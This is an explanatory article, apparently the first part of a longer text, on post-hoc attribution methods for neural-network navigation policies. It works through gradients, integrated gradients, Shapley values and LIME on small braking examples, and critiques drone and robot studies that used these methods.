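# Post-hoc explanation of neural network navigation decisions: multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and recurrent networks

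## What is a post-hoc explanation of a navigation network?

A navigation network is a trained neural network whose output is a movement command, a route choice or a planned path. Such networks now choose the speed or heading of some cars, drones, ships and small robots. They are long chains of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by repeated small corrections. A policy is the rule that turns what a vehicle observes into what it does next, and in these vehicles nobody has written that rule down. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a network's decision, produced after training and without replacing the network. The methods come from explainable AI. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) points out that early work in this field dealt mostly with networks that make one isolated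 decision, such as labelling a picture.

### One command, several questions

In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, He, Aouf and Song (2020) trained a simulated drone to reach a goal 70 metres away across a field of scattered stones. Ten times a second, the network receives a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance, and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, the angle to it, and the drone's current forward speed, climb speed and rate of turn. It outputs a new forward speed, climb speed and rate of turn. At step 53 of one test flight, with a stone close ahead, the output amounted to "slow down, climb and turn right".

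He and colleagues explained the slowing and the turn with an attribution, which is a score for how much each input contributed to one output. They attributed both actions to the image. A visual feature that responds to both edges of the stone contributed most to the slowing, and another, which covers the stone's right edge and the open space beside it, contributed to the turn.

If the scores are right, they show which inputs mattered, but a person who asks why the drone turned may want to know something else. An accident investigator may want to know what would have changed the command, for instance whether the drone would have flown straight on if the stone had stood a metre further left. An engineer who must decide whether the drone may fly near people will care more about the general rule, such as whether it always passes obstacles on the side with more room. Some networks also have a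 memory, so a drone might turn because of a stone that left the camera's view two seconds ago. Explaining such a turn requires knowing what the network had stored. The network of He and colleagues keeps nothing from one step to the next, so it doesn't raise this question.

The answers can differ within a single flight. At step 0 the same network also commanded a right turn, but the scores attributed it to the angle between the drone's heading and the goal. That angle was also the most important input to the turning command over 20 flights and 2,858 steps. This overall pattern would be the wrong explanation for step 53, where the stone mattered more. He and colleagues call feature attribution "still pretty shallow" because it does not explain how the network combines the features into an answer.

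### Three kinds of network

A multilayer perceptron reads a list of numbers, such as distances, speeds and angles. Each unit in its hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple bend. The commonest bend is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With one hidden layer, the command *a* for an input list *x* is

$$a = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) + c$$

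where *W* and *V* are tables of weights and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Without the ReLU the whole formula would shrink to one weighted sum, and anyone could read the policy off it: so much per metre to the obstacle, so much per degree to the goal. With the ReLU, units switch on and off as the inputs change, so the effect of one more metre depends on all the other inputs. Much of the difficulty of explaining these networks starts there, and it does not take a large network. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026), a flight controller passes 17 inputs through two hidden layers of 64 units to 4 outputs, which makes about 5,600 adjustable numbers (its bend is a smooth curve, the tanh). The drone in *GustPilot* (2026) has a policy of the same general design, which reads the drone's own motion and the position of the next gate and returns velocity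 commands for flying through that gate in wind.

A convolutional network reads images. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is a feature map, a new image that is bright wherever the filter's pattern occurs. For filter *k* and a single-channel image *I*,

$$F_k(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u,v} w_k(u,v)\, I(i+u,\, j+v) + b_k\Big)$$

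Later layers slide more filters over these maps, combining edges into larger shapes. The "visual features" at step 53 were maps from the last of these layers.

A recurrent network reads a sequence. It carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one moment to the next, and computes the new state from the old one and the latest observation *o*:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U o_t + b)$$

The command then depends on $h_t$, and so, through the earlier states, on everything the vehicle has observed since it set off. Most navigation networks use a refined version, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which also computes how much of each old number to keep. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), a drone with a recurrent policy had to fly to the spot where someone had taken a given photograph. It succeeded in 84% of 25 real flights, although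 30.5% of the video frames never arrived. Inspecting the current image could not reveal what the drone's memory contributed during those gaps.

### One vehicle, several networks

A single navigation policy often combines all three kinds of network. *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) describes a drone policy of about 2.2 million weights in which convolutional layers read a depth image, two small perceptrons read the drone's state and the direction of the goal, and a GRU supplies the memory. The policy adds the outputs of the three branches and feeds the sum to the GRU, and a final layer turns the hidden state into thrust and heading. This layout alone partly explains the policy's behaviour. The goal input points straight at the goal and carries no information about obstacles, so any avoidance has to come from depth images, present or past. But after the branches are added, no single number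 inside the network depends on the image or the goal alone, so explaining the later layers requires separating their contributions.

One of the two main ways to train such networks is imitation learning, in which engineers record what human drivers or an expert program did and adjust the weights until the network's outputs match. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this method from ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering, to PilotNet, a convolutional network that learned from human driving and steered a car on real roads. They also describe how plain imitation is ambiguous at a junction, where the same view can go with a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the driver is headed. Later systems therefore also take a route command as input, and an explanation that scores only the pixels will miss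 the command's effect.

In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, usually in simulation. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) gave their drone 30 points for reaching the goal and took away 10 for a crash. They also rewarded progress towards the goal, with smaller terms for clearance and heading. Training took 40 million simulated steps and 34 minutes. Azad and colleagues used a newer variant in which the simulator is differentiable, so the training program can calculate directly how each weight affects the whole simulated flight.

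The reward records what the engineers asked for, but the policy may satisfy it by a rule they did not have in mind, so the reward alone may not explain the policy's decisions. Azad and colleagues describe earlier objectives that penalised a drone for approaching the nearest obstacle but not for moving sideways, and the resulting policies drifted into obstacles beside them. The team attributes most collisions of such policies in tight spaces to motion in directions the camera does not observe. Adding penalties for sideways flight, for a heading that differs from the direction of motion and for speed near obstacles, along with a wider range of training speeds, cut the collision rate by 65% in simulation. These crashes also show a limit of every method that scores inputs, because an obstacle that never appeared in the image cannot receive a score.

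The largest self-driving car systems have moved to a different architecture, the transformer, which also underlies large language models. In late 2025, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reported that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve were all moving toward transformers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language component for unusual scenes, and a decoder that generates the car's path. The full models are too big to run on a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. A separate onboard layer checks the paths the smaller models produce.

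The older designs are still used where weight and power are limited or reactions must be fast, and as parts of larger systems. The convolutional policy of Ou and colleagues runs on a microcontroller aboard a 56-gram drone and completed 14 of 17 real flights through obstacle courses. In *QuadAgent* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), large language and vision-language models on the ground interpret spoken-style instructions, while a small convolutional recurrent network on the drone runs 30 times a second to avoid obstacles. *AutoE2E* (2026), an open driving model from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group, combines a convolutional network for the camera images, a transformer that merges them into a view from above, and a GRU that plans the next 6.4 seconds. The GRU steps through 64 future moments of one plan, and its hidden state holds the plan so far, so a method meant to uncover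 memories of past scenes would not find them there.

### The vocabulary of explanation

Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, separate post-hoc explanations from intrinsic ones, where the model is readable as built. They give the example of a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, as an intrinsically readable model. Built-in readability is a matter of degree. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that a person can work through a small tree by hand, can follow a larger one only piece by piece, and needs mathematical tools for one that is larger still. Waymo's system falls in between. Its fast component lists the objects it has detected, and Understanding AI points out that engineers can check the system's perception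 by comparing such a list with what is really in the scene. Explaining how the decoder got from the objects to a path is still left to post-hoc methods.

An explanation is local if it explains one decision, such as the one at step 53, and global if it explains the whole policy, as the averages over 2,858 steps are meant to do. A model-agnostic method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any network. LIME, for example, alters the input many times and fits a weighted sum to the resulting changes in output. A model-specific method uses the network's internals, such as its feature maps. He et al. used a model-specific approximation to Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors.

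Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that an explanation is always for some audience, and what is clear to a control engineer may be useless to a passenger. This is sensible, but it invites a common confusion in the field between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reports what the network used. The stone's edge at step 53 is a highly plausible reason to turn because a human pilot would give the same reason, but that also makes it weak evidence about the network. He and colleagues largely judged their explanations by whether they made sense. When some did not, they blamed imperfect training and proposed to improve the network. They may well be right, but a faulty explanation method could equally produce a senseless explanation of a sound network, and looking at the picture will not show whether the network or the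 method is at fault.

Explanations in fluent language raise the same difficulty. Some recent driving models produce a written chain of reasoning along with the planned path. *AutoE2E*, whose model leaves out language, argues that such text helps only if someone has shown that it corresponds to the action taken. It adds that work on these models mostly assumes this without checking.

### Which methods go with which network

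Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications and sorted post-hoc methods by the type of model they explain. The table gives their findings for the three networks, with the questions phrased in terms of navigation.

| Network | Usual post-hoc methods in 2019 | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Simplification into a tree or rules; scores for each input; visualisation | Which distances, speeds and angles mattered? What simpler rule gives nearly the same commands? |
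| Convolutional network | Heatmaps, which draw scores over the image; pictures of what a filter responds to | Which part of the scene mattered? What patterns has the network learned to pick out? |
| Recurrent network | Scores for each input, carried back through earlier time steps | Which observations mattered, and how long ago? |

Simplification suits small perceptrons but gets harder with every added layer, so researchers turned increasingly to input scores for deeper ones. According to the survey, convolutional networks are easier to explain because people are good at understanding visual data. This reason concerns the plausibility of an explanation, since a heatmap is easy to read whether or not it is accurate. The survey found few contributions on recurrent networks, and some of those changed the network's design to make it more readable, which is not post-hoc explanation in the strict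 sense.

The table records what researchers had tried by 2019 but doesn't show what works. Its three rows also fit real vehicles only loosely, since a policy like *ClearNav* belongs in all of them. He et al. dealt with this by using one scoring scheme throughout and presenting the result as a heatmap for the image and a sentence for the numbers.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also discuss a second way of sorting methods, taken from an earlier survey, that applies to all three networks. Some methods answer "why does this particular input leads to this particular output?", and others answer "what information does the network contain?" They compare this to the difference between a program's execution trace and its data structures. The second question is hard to avoid for a vehicle with a memory. One way to answer it is to use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen fact, such as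 the distance to the goal, from the network's internal numbers.

### Why a steering command is harder to explain than a label

An image classifier scores each of a fixed set of labels, so an explanation can address why it chose one label over another, such as "stone" over "tree". A turn of twelve degrees per second has no ready alternative to compare it with, so whoever explains it has to supply one. He and colleagues used a baseline, a reference input against which to measure contributions. Their baseline was an empty scene with the drone at rest and the goal 70 metres straight ahead, for which the network commanded 3.71 metres per second forward and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. They described every other command relative to this one, as slower, faster or about the same, and likewise for climbing and turning.

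The choice of baseline has odd consequences. At step 0, when the drone had just taken off, the description already included "slow down", which meant slower than 3.71 metres per second, not braking. More seriously, the network steers to the right even when there is nothing to avoid and the goal is straight ahead. Attributions built on this baseline cannot show this, because the scores account only for departures from the reference output.

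Navigation decisions also come in series. The test flight reached its goal at step 160, and a command that looks strange on its own may be the start of a manoeuvre that takes twenty steps. Baier and colleagues' main objection to carrying attribution over from classifiers is that it may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent would deal with the consequences. They suggest that satisfying explanations may need units other than the single step, such as whole trajectories and key events.

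Finally, each action changes the next input. A drone that turns right receives a different image a tenth of a second later, whereas mislabelling a photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Guan and colleagues describe how errors compound in policies trained by imitation. A small deviation leads to a situation that was rare in the training data, the network handles it worse, and the errors grow until the vehicle leaves its route or hits something. The last command before a collision may therefore have been a reasonable response to a view the vehicle should never have reached, in which case even a perfectly faithful explanation of that command would not reveal the mistake made seconds earlier.

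Tests on recorded drives hide this problem because the network's output doesn't affect the next frame. In these open-loop tests, engineers replay a log and compare the network's planned path with the one the driver took. *AutoE2E* reports an average error of 0.745 metres over three seconds in such a test, and states that the model has not yet been validated in control of a vehicle. Explanations computed on such logs have the same limitation, because they cover only frames that a human driver steered into.

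## Which inputs pushed a multilayer perceptron towards its command?

The inputs of a multilayer perceptron usually have names, such as speed or distance to the nearest obstacle, so a score for each input is easy to read. Deciding what the score should measure is harder. Researchers mostly choose among four definitions: gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME. Hickling and colleagues found that the most common methods of scoring inputs in reinforcement learning research were LIME and SHAP, which is a set of approximations to Shapley values.

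A network with one ReLU unit and two inputs is enough to show how the definitions differ. Suppose it computes a braking command from the vehicle's speed $v$ and the distance $d$ to the obstacle ahead, in convenient units:

$$\text{brake} = \mathrm{ReLU}(v - d)$$

The vehicle brakes only when its speed $v$ exceeds its distance $d$ from the obstacle. With $v = 3$ and $d = 1$, the command is 2. Dividing this 2 between speed and distance requires a baseline. Here the baseline is a vehicle at rest with the obstacle 4 units away, for which the command is 0.

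### Gradients

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the command would change if that input rose very slightly. Training programs already compute such slopes by working backwards through the network, so obtaining them takes very little computation.

At $v = 3$ and $d = 1$ the unit is on, and the slopes are +1 for speed and −1 for distance. These slopes correctly describe the effect of a small increase in either input. To turn them into shares of the command, one multiplies each slope by its input's difference from the baseline. Speed gets 1 × (3 − 0) = 3 and distance gets −1 × (1 − 4) = 3. The total is 6, but the command only rose from 0 to 2. The total is too high because the calculation applies the final slopes to the whole path from the baseline, although the unit was off for most of it.

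Gradients can also miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ a score of zero even though $x$ alone produced the output. The same thing happens when a network already commands full braking. An obstacle may be the only reason for the braking, but moving it an inch doesn't change the command, so its distance scores zero.

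### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to average the slopes along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the braking example, the speed is $3\alpha$ and the distance is $4 - 3\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. The unit switches on when $6\alpha - 4$ passes zero, two thirds of the way along. The slopes are therefore zero over the first two thirds, then +1 for speed and −1 for distance over the last third. The scores are 3 × ⅓ = 1 for speed and −3 × −⅓ = 1 for distance.

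These scores add up to 2, the actual change in the command. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any network made of the usual units, because adding up the slopes along a path always recovers the total change. In practice a program adds up slopes at a limited number of points, so comparing the total with the change in output shows whether it used enough points. This checks only the arithmetic, not the choice of baseline, because the scores for a bad baseline also add up.

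### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives the average of what their arrival added. For a network, the inputs are the members. Let $c(S)$ be the command when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. With $n$ inputs in the full set $N$, the score of input $i$ is

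$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[c(S \cup \{i\}) - c(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. For the brake, $c$ is 0 with neither input, ReLU(3 − 4) = 0 with speed alone, ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 with distance alone, and 2 with both. Whichever input is added second raises $c$ by 2. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each scores 1.

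Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that together single out this formula:

- The scores add up to the whole difference between the output and the reference output.
- Two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- An input that never adds anything scores zero.
- If one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

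Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved a similar result for explanations that are sums of scores. Their version includes a consistency condition: if engineers change a network so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, the input's score cannot fall.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the properties that make these scores unique hold relative to the chosen game. Somebody has to decide what an absent input looks like before the theorem applies, and the theorem doesn't specify how. The uniqueness that many papers cite is therefore a weaker reason to trust the scores than it seems.

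Integrated gradients also have a uniqueness theorem, under which they are the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. They agree with Shapley values on the brake but can disagree elsewhere, as in this example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues. Suppose a robot's speed command is the smaller of its clearance, now 1, and its distance to the goal, now 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients credit the resulting speed of 1 entirely to the clearance, because clearance is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values credit each input with ½, because neither alone would have let the robot move. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the methods "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients suit an engineer who wants to know which limit is holding the robot back, and Shapley values suit one who wants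 to know what the robot needed in order to move at all.

### Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's command for every subset of its $n$ inputs, which takes $2^n$ evaluations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names two approximations that researchers have used on policies, Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP.

Kernel SHAP treats the scores as the coefficients of a weighted sum. It switches random subsets of inputs to their actual values, records the commands, and finds the scores that best reproduce them. A subset of size $s$ counts with weight

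$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

and the fit must be exact when all inputs are present and when none are. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every subset included, the fit returns the Shapley values. For the brake, the two scores must add up to 2 while each should come as close as possible to 0, the command with that input alone. The best compromise is 1 and 1. With sampled subsets the result varies somewhat from run to run, and Chen and colleagues advise users to check that it has settled.

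DeepSHAP works through the network's layers instead. At each unit, it replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. In the brake, the ReLU's input rises by 6, from −4 to 2, and its output rises by 2, so the ratio is ⅓. Speed and distance each account for 3 of the 6, so each again receives an attribution of 1. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) works out when such rules match the Shapley values of a small network component.

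In networks with several layers the match is only approximate, and the error can depend on the wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that always produce the same output:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(v) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(d)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d)\big)$$

At $v = 3$ and $d = 1$, with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The ratio rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the left-hand network, but 2 and −1 for the right-hand one. So under the ratio rule, two vehicles that behave identically in every situation could receive different explanations.

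### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to explain a decision by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour nearby. LIME creates many altered copies $z$ of the input $x$, runs the network $f$ on each, and fits a readable model $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Closer copies count for more. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

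where $D$ is the distance between copy and original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

The choice of $\sigma$ matters even for the brake. If a combination's weight is multiplied by $a$ for each input at its baseline value, the best fit to the same four combinations of actual and baseline values gives speed and distance scores of $2/(1+a)$ each. The scores are close to 1 when all combinations have nearly equal weight. When the original input has almost all the weight, they approach 2 each, so their sum approaches twice the total to be shared out. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rough judgement. Kernel SHAP does the same kind of fit with prescribed weights.

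Choosing the copies at random also makes LIME's scores uncertain, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses. Where the network's output bends sharply near the input, no weighted sum will fit well, but Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the size of the misfit, which gives them a useful warning.

Aas and colleagues add that Shapley values explain how an output differs from the average output over all situations, while LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar ones. If a car brakes hard in fog, Shapley values might give the fog a high score and LIME a low one if all the similar scenes are foggy too.

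| Method | Scores for speed and distance | Cost of explaining one command |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 3 and 3 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 1 | 20 to 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Exact Shapley values | 1 and 1 | $2^n$ evaluations per baseline: 64 for 6 inputs, 131,072 for 17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1 and 1 | One evaluation per sampled subset and baseline, often thousands in all |
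| DeepSHAP | 1 and 1 | One forward and one backward pass per baseline |
| LIME | Between 1 and 2 each | One evaluation per altered copy; Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in a timing test |

Exact Shapley values are practical for a small perceptron with a single baseline, even beyond the limit of about ten inputs that Aas and colleagues suggest. The flight controller with 17 inputs and about 5,600 adjustable numbers would need roughly 700 million multiplications per command, which would take an ordinary computer about a second. That is too slow to produce explanations on board ten times a second, but an accident investigator could calculate the exact values instead of approximating them. With dozens of inputs or thousands of baselines, the exact calculation becomes impractical, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is one sign that researchers are still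 looking for estimates that need less computation.

### What counts as normal

Moving the baseline obstacle from 4 units away to 2 leaves the baseline command at 0 and changes neither the network nor the actual situation. But speed alone now produces ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Speed therefore adds 1 if it is switched to its actual value first and 2 if it is switched second, so it scores 1.5. Distance adds 0 or 1 and scores 0.5. Integrated gradients give the same two scores. Whether speed and distance were equally responsible, or speed was three times as responsible, therefore depends on how far away an obstacle normally is.

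Both answers are valid, since each compares the braking with a different alternative, but bar charts of scores are rarely labelled with that alternative. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025), a robotics study that uses integrated gradients, also chooses a "null input" for which the model's output is approximately zero. Both baselines in the braking case satisfy this rule, so it cannot decide between them. An all-zero baseline would be worse, because a distance of zero means that the vehicle has already hit the obstacle.

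The meaning of zero can also depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Chen and colleagues show a simple model in which being male scores 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1, though the predictions are identical. A heading has the same problem, because zero may mean north in one system and straight towards the goal in another.

A common alternative is to use many baselines drawn from recorded data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) warns against averaging the baselines instead of the scores. In the brake example, averaging the scores from baselines with obstacles at distances 4 and 2 gives 1.25 and 0.75, while a single baseline at the average distance of 3 gives 1 and 1. Averaging the scores makes the comparison less arbitrary, but the result depends on the recordings used, so a braking command will get different scores against motorway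 driving than against car parks. Chen and colleagues ask anyone who publishes Shapley values to report the baselines and the estimation method.

### The quadrotor study in full

He and colleagues applied these ideas to the drone that flew among stones. Its convolutional layers reduce the depth image to a short list of numbers, each the average brightness of one feature map. A perceptron takes these numbers along with the six for goal and motion. The team trained the network in AirSim, a flight simulator, for 200,000 time steps, or about 1,000 flights, which took seven hours on a desktop computer. After training, about 75% of its flights reached the goal without a collision.

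The team chose DeepSHAP over gradients because an important input can have a gradient of zero when the network is saturated. DeepSHAP is also fast enough to explain every command during flight. Their reference input was the drone at rest in an empty scene, 70 metres from its goal. For this input, the network's output included a vertical speed of −0.03 metres per second, which is practically level flight.

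At step 0, the team attributed both the right turn and the slowing to the angle between the drone's heading and the goal. At step 53, the drone climbed as it turned right, and the team attributed the climb mainly to an image feature that covered the stone and some of the ground. At step 89, the drone slowed, climbed and turned left, which the team again attributed to the image. To show where these features lay in the image, the team summed the feature maps, weighted by their SHAP values, a variant of class activation mapping.

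In the global summary over 20 flights, two image features ranked highest for forward speed, followed by the drone's current speed. For turning, the angle to the goal ranked highest, and its score rose with the angle. The faster the drone was already turning one way, the more its current rate of turn pushed the command the other way, resembling the damping an engineer would build into a steering controller. For climbing, the paper's text lists the image features as the largest contributor, but the caption of its summary plot lists the distance to the goal. Both could be true if the text refers to the image features combined and the plot shows them separately.

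The reference input explains part of these results. DeepSHAP gives a score of zero to any input that equals its reference value. At step 0 the drone was 70 metres from its goal and had barely started to move, so distance and speed were at or near their reference values. That left the angle as almost the only one of the six state numbers that could score much. The explanation for step 0 may well be correct, but with this reference the method could hardly have produced a different one. The distance to the goal moves further from its reference of 70 metres throughout every flight, so it can receive a larger score as the drone gets closer.

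He and colleagues do not report how many of their explanations made no sense, or which ones. They also did not test the explanations. They could have replaced the highest-scoring input with its reference value to see whether the command changed more than when they replaced a low-scoring one, repeated the analysis with another reference, or compared DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values. The three steps they explained in detail come from a flight that reached its goal. About one flight in four did not, and explanations of those failures would have been more useful to an engineer.

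He and colleagues tested the navigation on a real drone, which flew around a large tree with a retrained network. The commands oscillated, which they had not done in simulation. The team blames differences between the simulator and the real world, but reports no attributions from these flights that might have shown which input was responsible.

### Speed, distance and time to collision

Many vehicles feed their networks overlapping information. Suppose a braking network reads speed, distance to an obstacle and time to collision, which is distance divided by speed. The car is now travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from the obstacle and 2 seconds from collision. The baseline is 5 metres per second, 50 metres and 10 seconds. Shapley values require the network's output for all eight combinations of current and baseline values, but six of these are physically impossible. For example,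 one combination puts the car at 10 metres per second, 50 metres away and 2 seconds from collision, when the true time would be 5 seconds.

Such states were absent from the training data, so nothing constrained the network's output there, but these outputs count towards the scores like any others. LIME has the same problem when it alters inputs independently. Integrated gradients avoid the mixtures, but their straight line can also pass through impossible states. Halfway along it, the car is doing 7.5 metres per second at 35 metres with 6 seconds left, when the time left at that speed and distance would be about 4.7 seconds. Aas and colleagues warn that Kernel SHAP, which treats inputs as independent, may give very wrong explanations when they are not, even if the model is only a weighted sum. A dishonest developer could also use the impossible states to mislead these methods, because a network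 can behave differently on them than on the road.

Chen and colleagues defend the use of unrealistic input combinations for some purposes. Feeding them to the network shows which inputs its computation depends on, which is useful for debugging but less useful for explaining why a car braked on a particular street.

One remedy is to fill in the absent inputs with values that fit the known ones. If speed is 10 and distance is 50, for example, time to collision becomes 5. This requires a model of how the inputs vary together, and Chen and colleagues compare several. Assuming bell-shaped distributions takes little computation but can give badly biased results, and distances that a sensor cuts off at its maximum range are not bell-shaped. A generative network is more flexible, but it is hard to check that it fills in every possible subset correctly. Chen and colleagues consider it more practical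 to train a copy of the original network that accepts missing inputs, which needs only one evaluation per subset. Both options make the explanation depend on a second network that somebody has to train and test.

Realistic filling also gives credit to inputs that the network ignores. In one linear example by Chen and colleagues, an input with a coefficient of zero scored as high as a closely related input that the output did depend on. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives a navigation example in which a vehicle's expected reward depends on road signs that show a direction and a distance. Under the vehicle's policy, a sign pointing right appears only 10 miles from the goal and one pointing left only 2 miles away. The direction therefore reveals the distance, and the two receive identical scores, −0.25 each at the far sign and +0.25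 each at the near one. This is reasonable if the question is what information each input carries. But an engineer could wrongly conclude from such scores that a car's network monitors time to collision, even when all the network's weights for that input are zero.

Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the scores of related inputs and reporting the total. The total is more stable but coarser, since it no longer separates speed from distance. Other researchers add a causal diagram showing which inputs determine others. Chen and colleagues object that such diagrams are unknown in most applications. This objection is weaker for vehicles, whose inputs partly obey known physics. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) compared causal scores with ordinary ones for a robot controlled by reinforcement learning.

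A simpler method works when one input is an exact formula of others. Time to collision, for example, is distance divided by speed, so one can treat that division as the network's first step and score only speed and distance. Every mixture then has a consistent time to collision. However, time to collision no longer gets its own score, and the method does not help with looser relationships, such as the tendency to drive slowly near obstacles.

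### Attribution studies from 2025 and 2026

Plain gradients remain popular despite their known faults. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) used them on a wheeled robot whose perceptron takes 15 laser distances and 2 numbers for the goal, and returns a forward speed and a turning speed. They explained only the forward speed. Most of the laser scores were near zero or positive, so more open space made the robot go faster. A virtual reality display outlined each object according to the score of the laser beam that hit it.

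Before drawing the outlines, the team dropped the scores' plus and minus signs and rescaled the scores at each moment to run from 0 to 1. The display therefore looks the same whether a nearer object would slow the robot down or speed it up. The highest score at each moment is also always 1, even when no object has much influence.

The team asked 24 people to rank five objects by their importance to the robot, and treated the order of the gradient scores as correct. Agreement with that order, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without. Ignoring ties, this means that people put about 7.6 of the 10 pairs of objects in the same order as the scores with the outlines, and 7.1 without. Participants without outlines did nearly as well, possibly by picking objects that were close or straight ahead. The experiment shows that people could read the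 display, but not whether the scores matched what drove the robot's decisions. The outlines had no significant effect on trust.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a perceptron to steer a simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. Its six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The perceptron estimates the total future reward for each of three actions (5 degrees left, straight on, 5 degrees right), and the aircraft takes the action with the highest estimate. At every step of one flight, the team computed the gradient of that highest estimate with respect to each input. The zone's coordinates scored highest between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft skirted the zone, and distance to the target scored highest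 afterwards. They interpret this as a shift of priority from safety to reaching the goal.

The interpretation is plausible, but the set-up gives reason to doubt it. The zone always lies in the same place in the paper's environment. An input that never changes acts like one of the network's constants, so many different weights for it would have produced exactly the same flights, each with a different gradient. The high score describes what would happen if the zone moved, which never occurred in training. The gradient also measures the wrong quantity for explaining a turn. An input that raises the estimates for left, straight and right by the same amount gets a high score but doesn't affect which way the aircraft goes. The gradient of the difference between the best and second-best estimates would come closer to explaining the choice.

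The same shortcuts appear in explanations of much larger models. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) explains a robot model that reads images, a written instruction and eight numbers for the robot's state. The paper's method multiplies each of the eight numbers by its gradient, which amounts to using a baseline of zero, and then rescales the results into shares. The rescaling hides any overshoot like the 6 in the braking example, and it cannot restore credit to an input whose slope is zero.

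## Can a simpler model stand in for the network?

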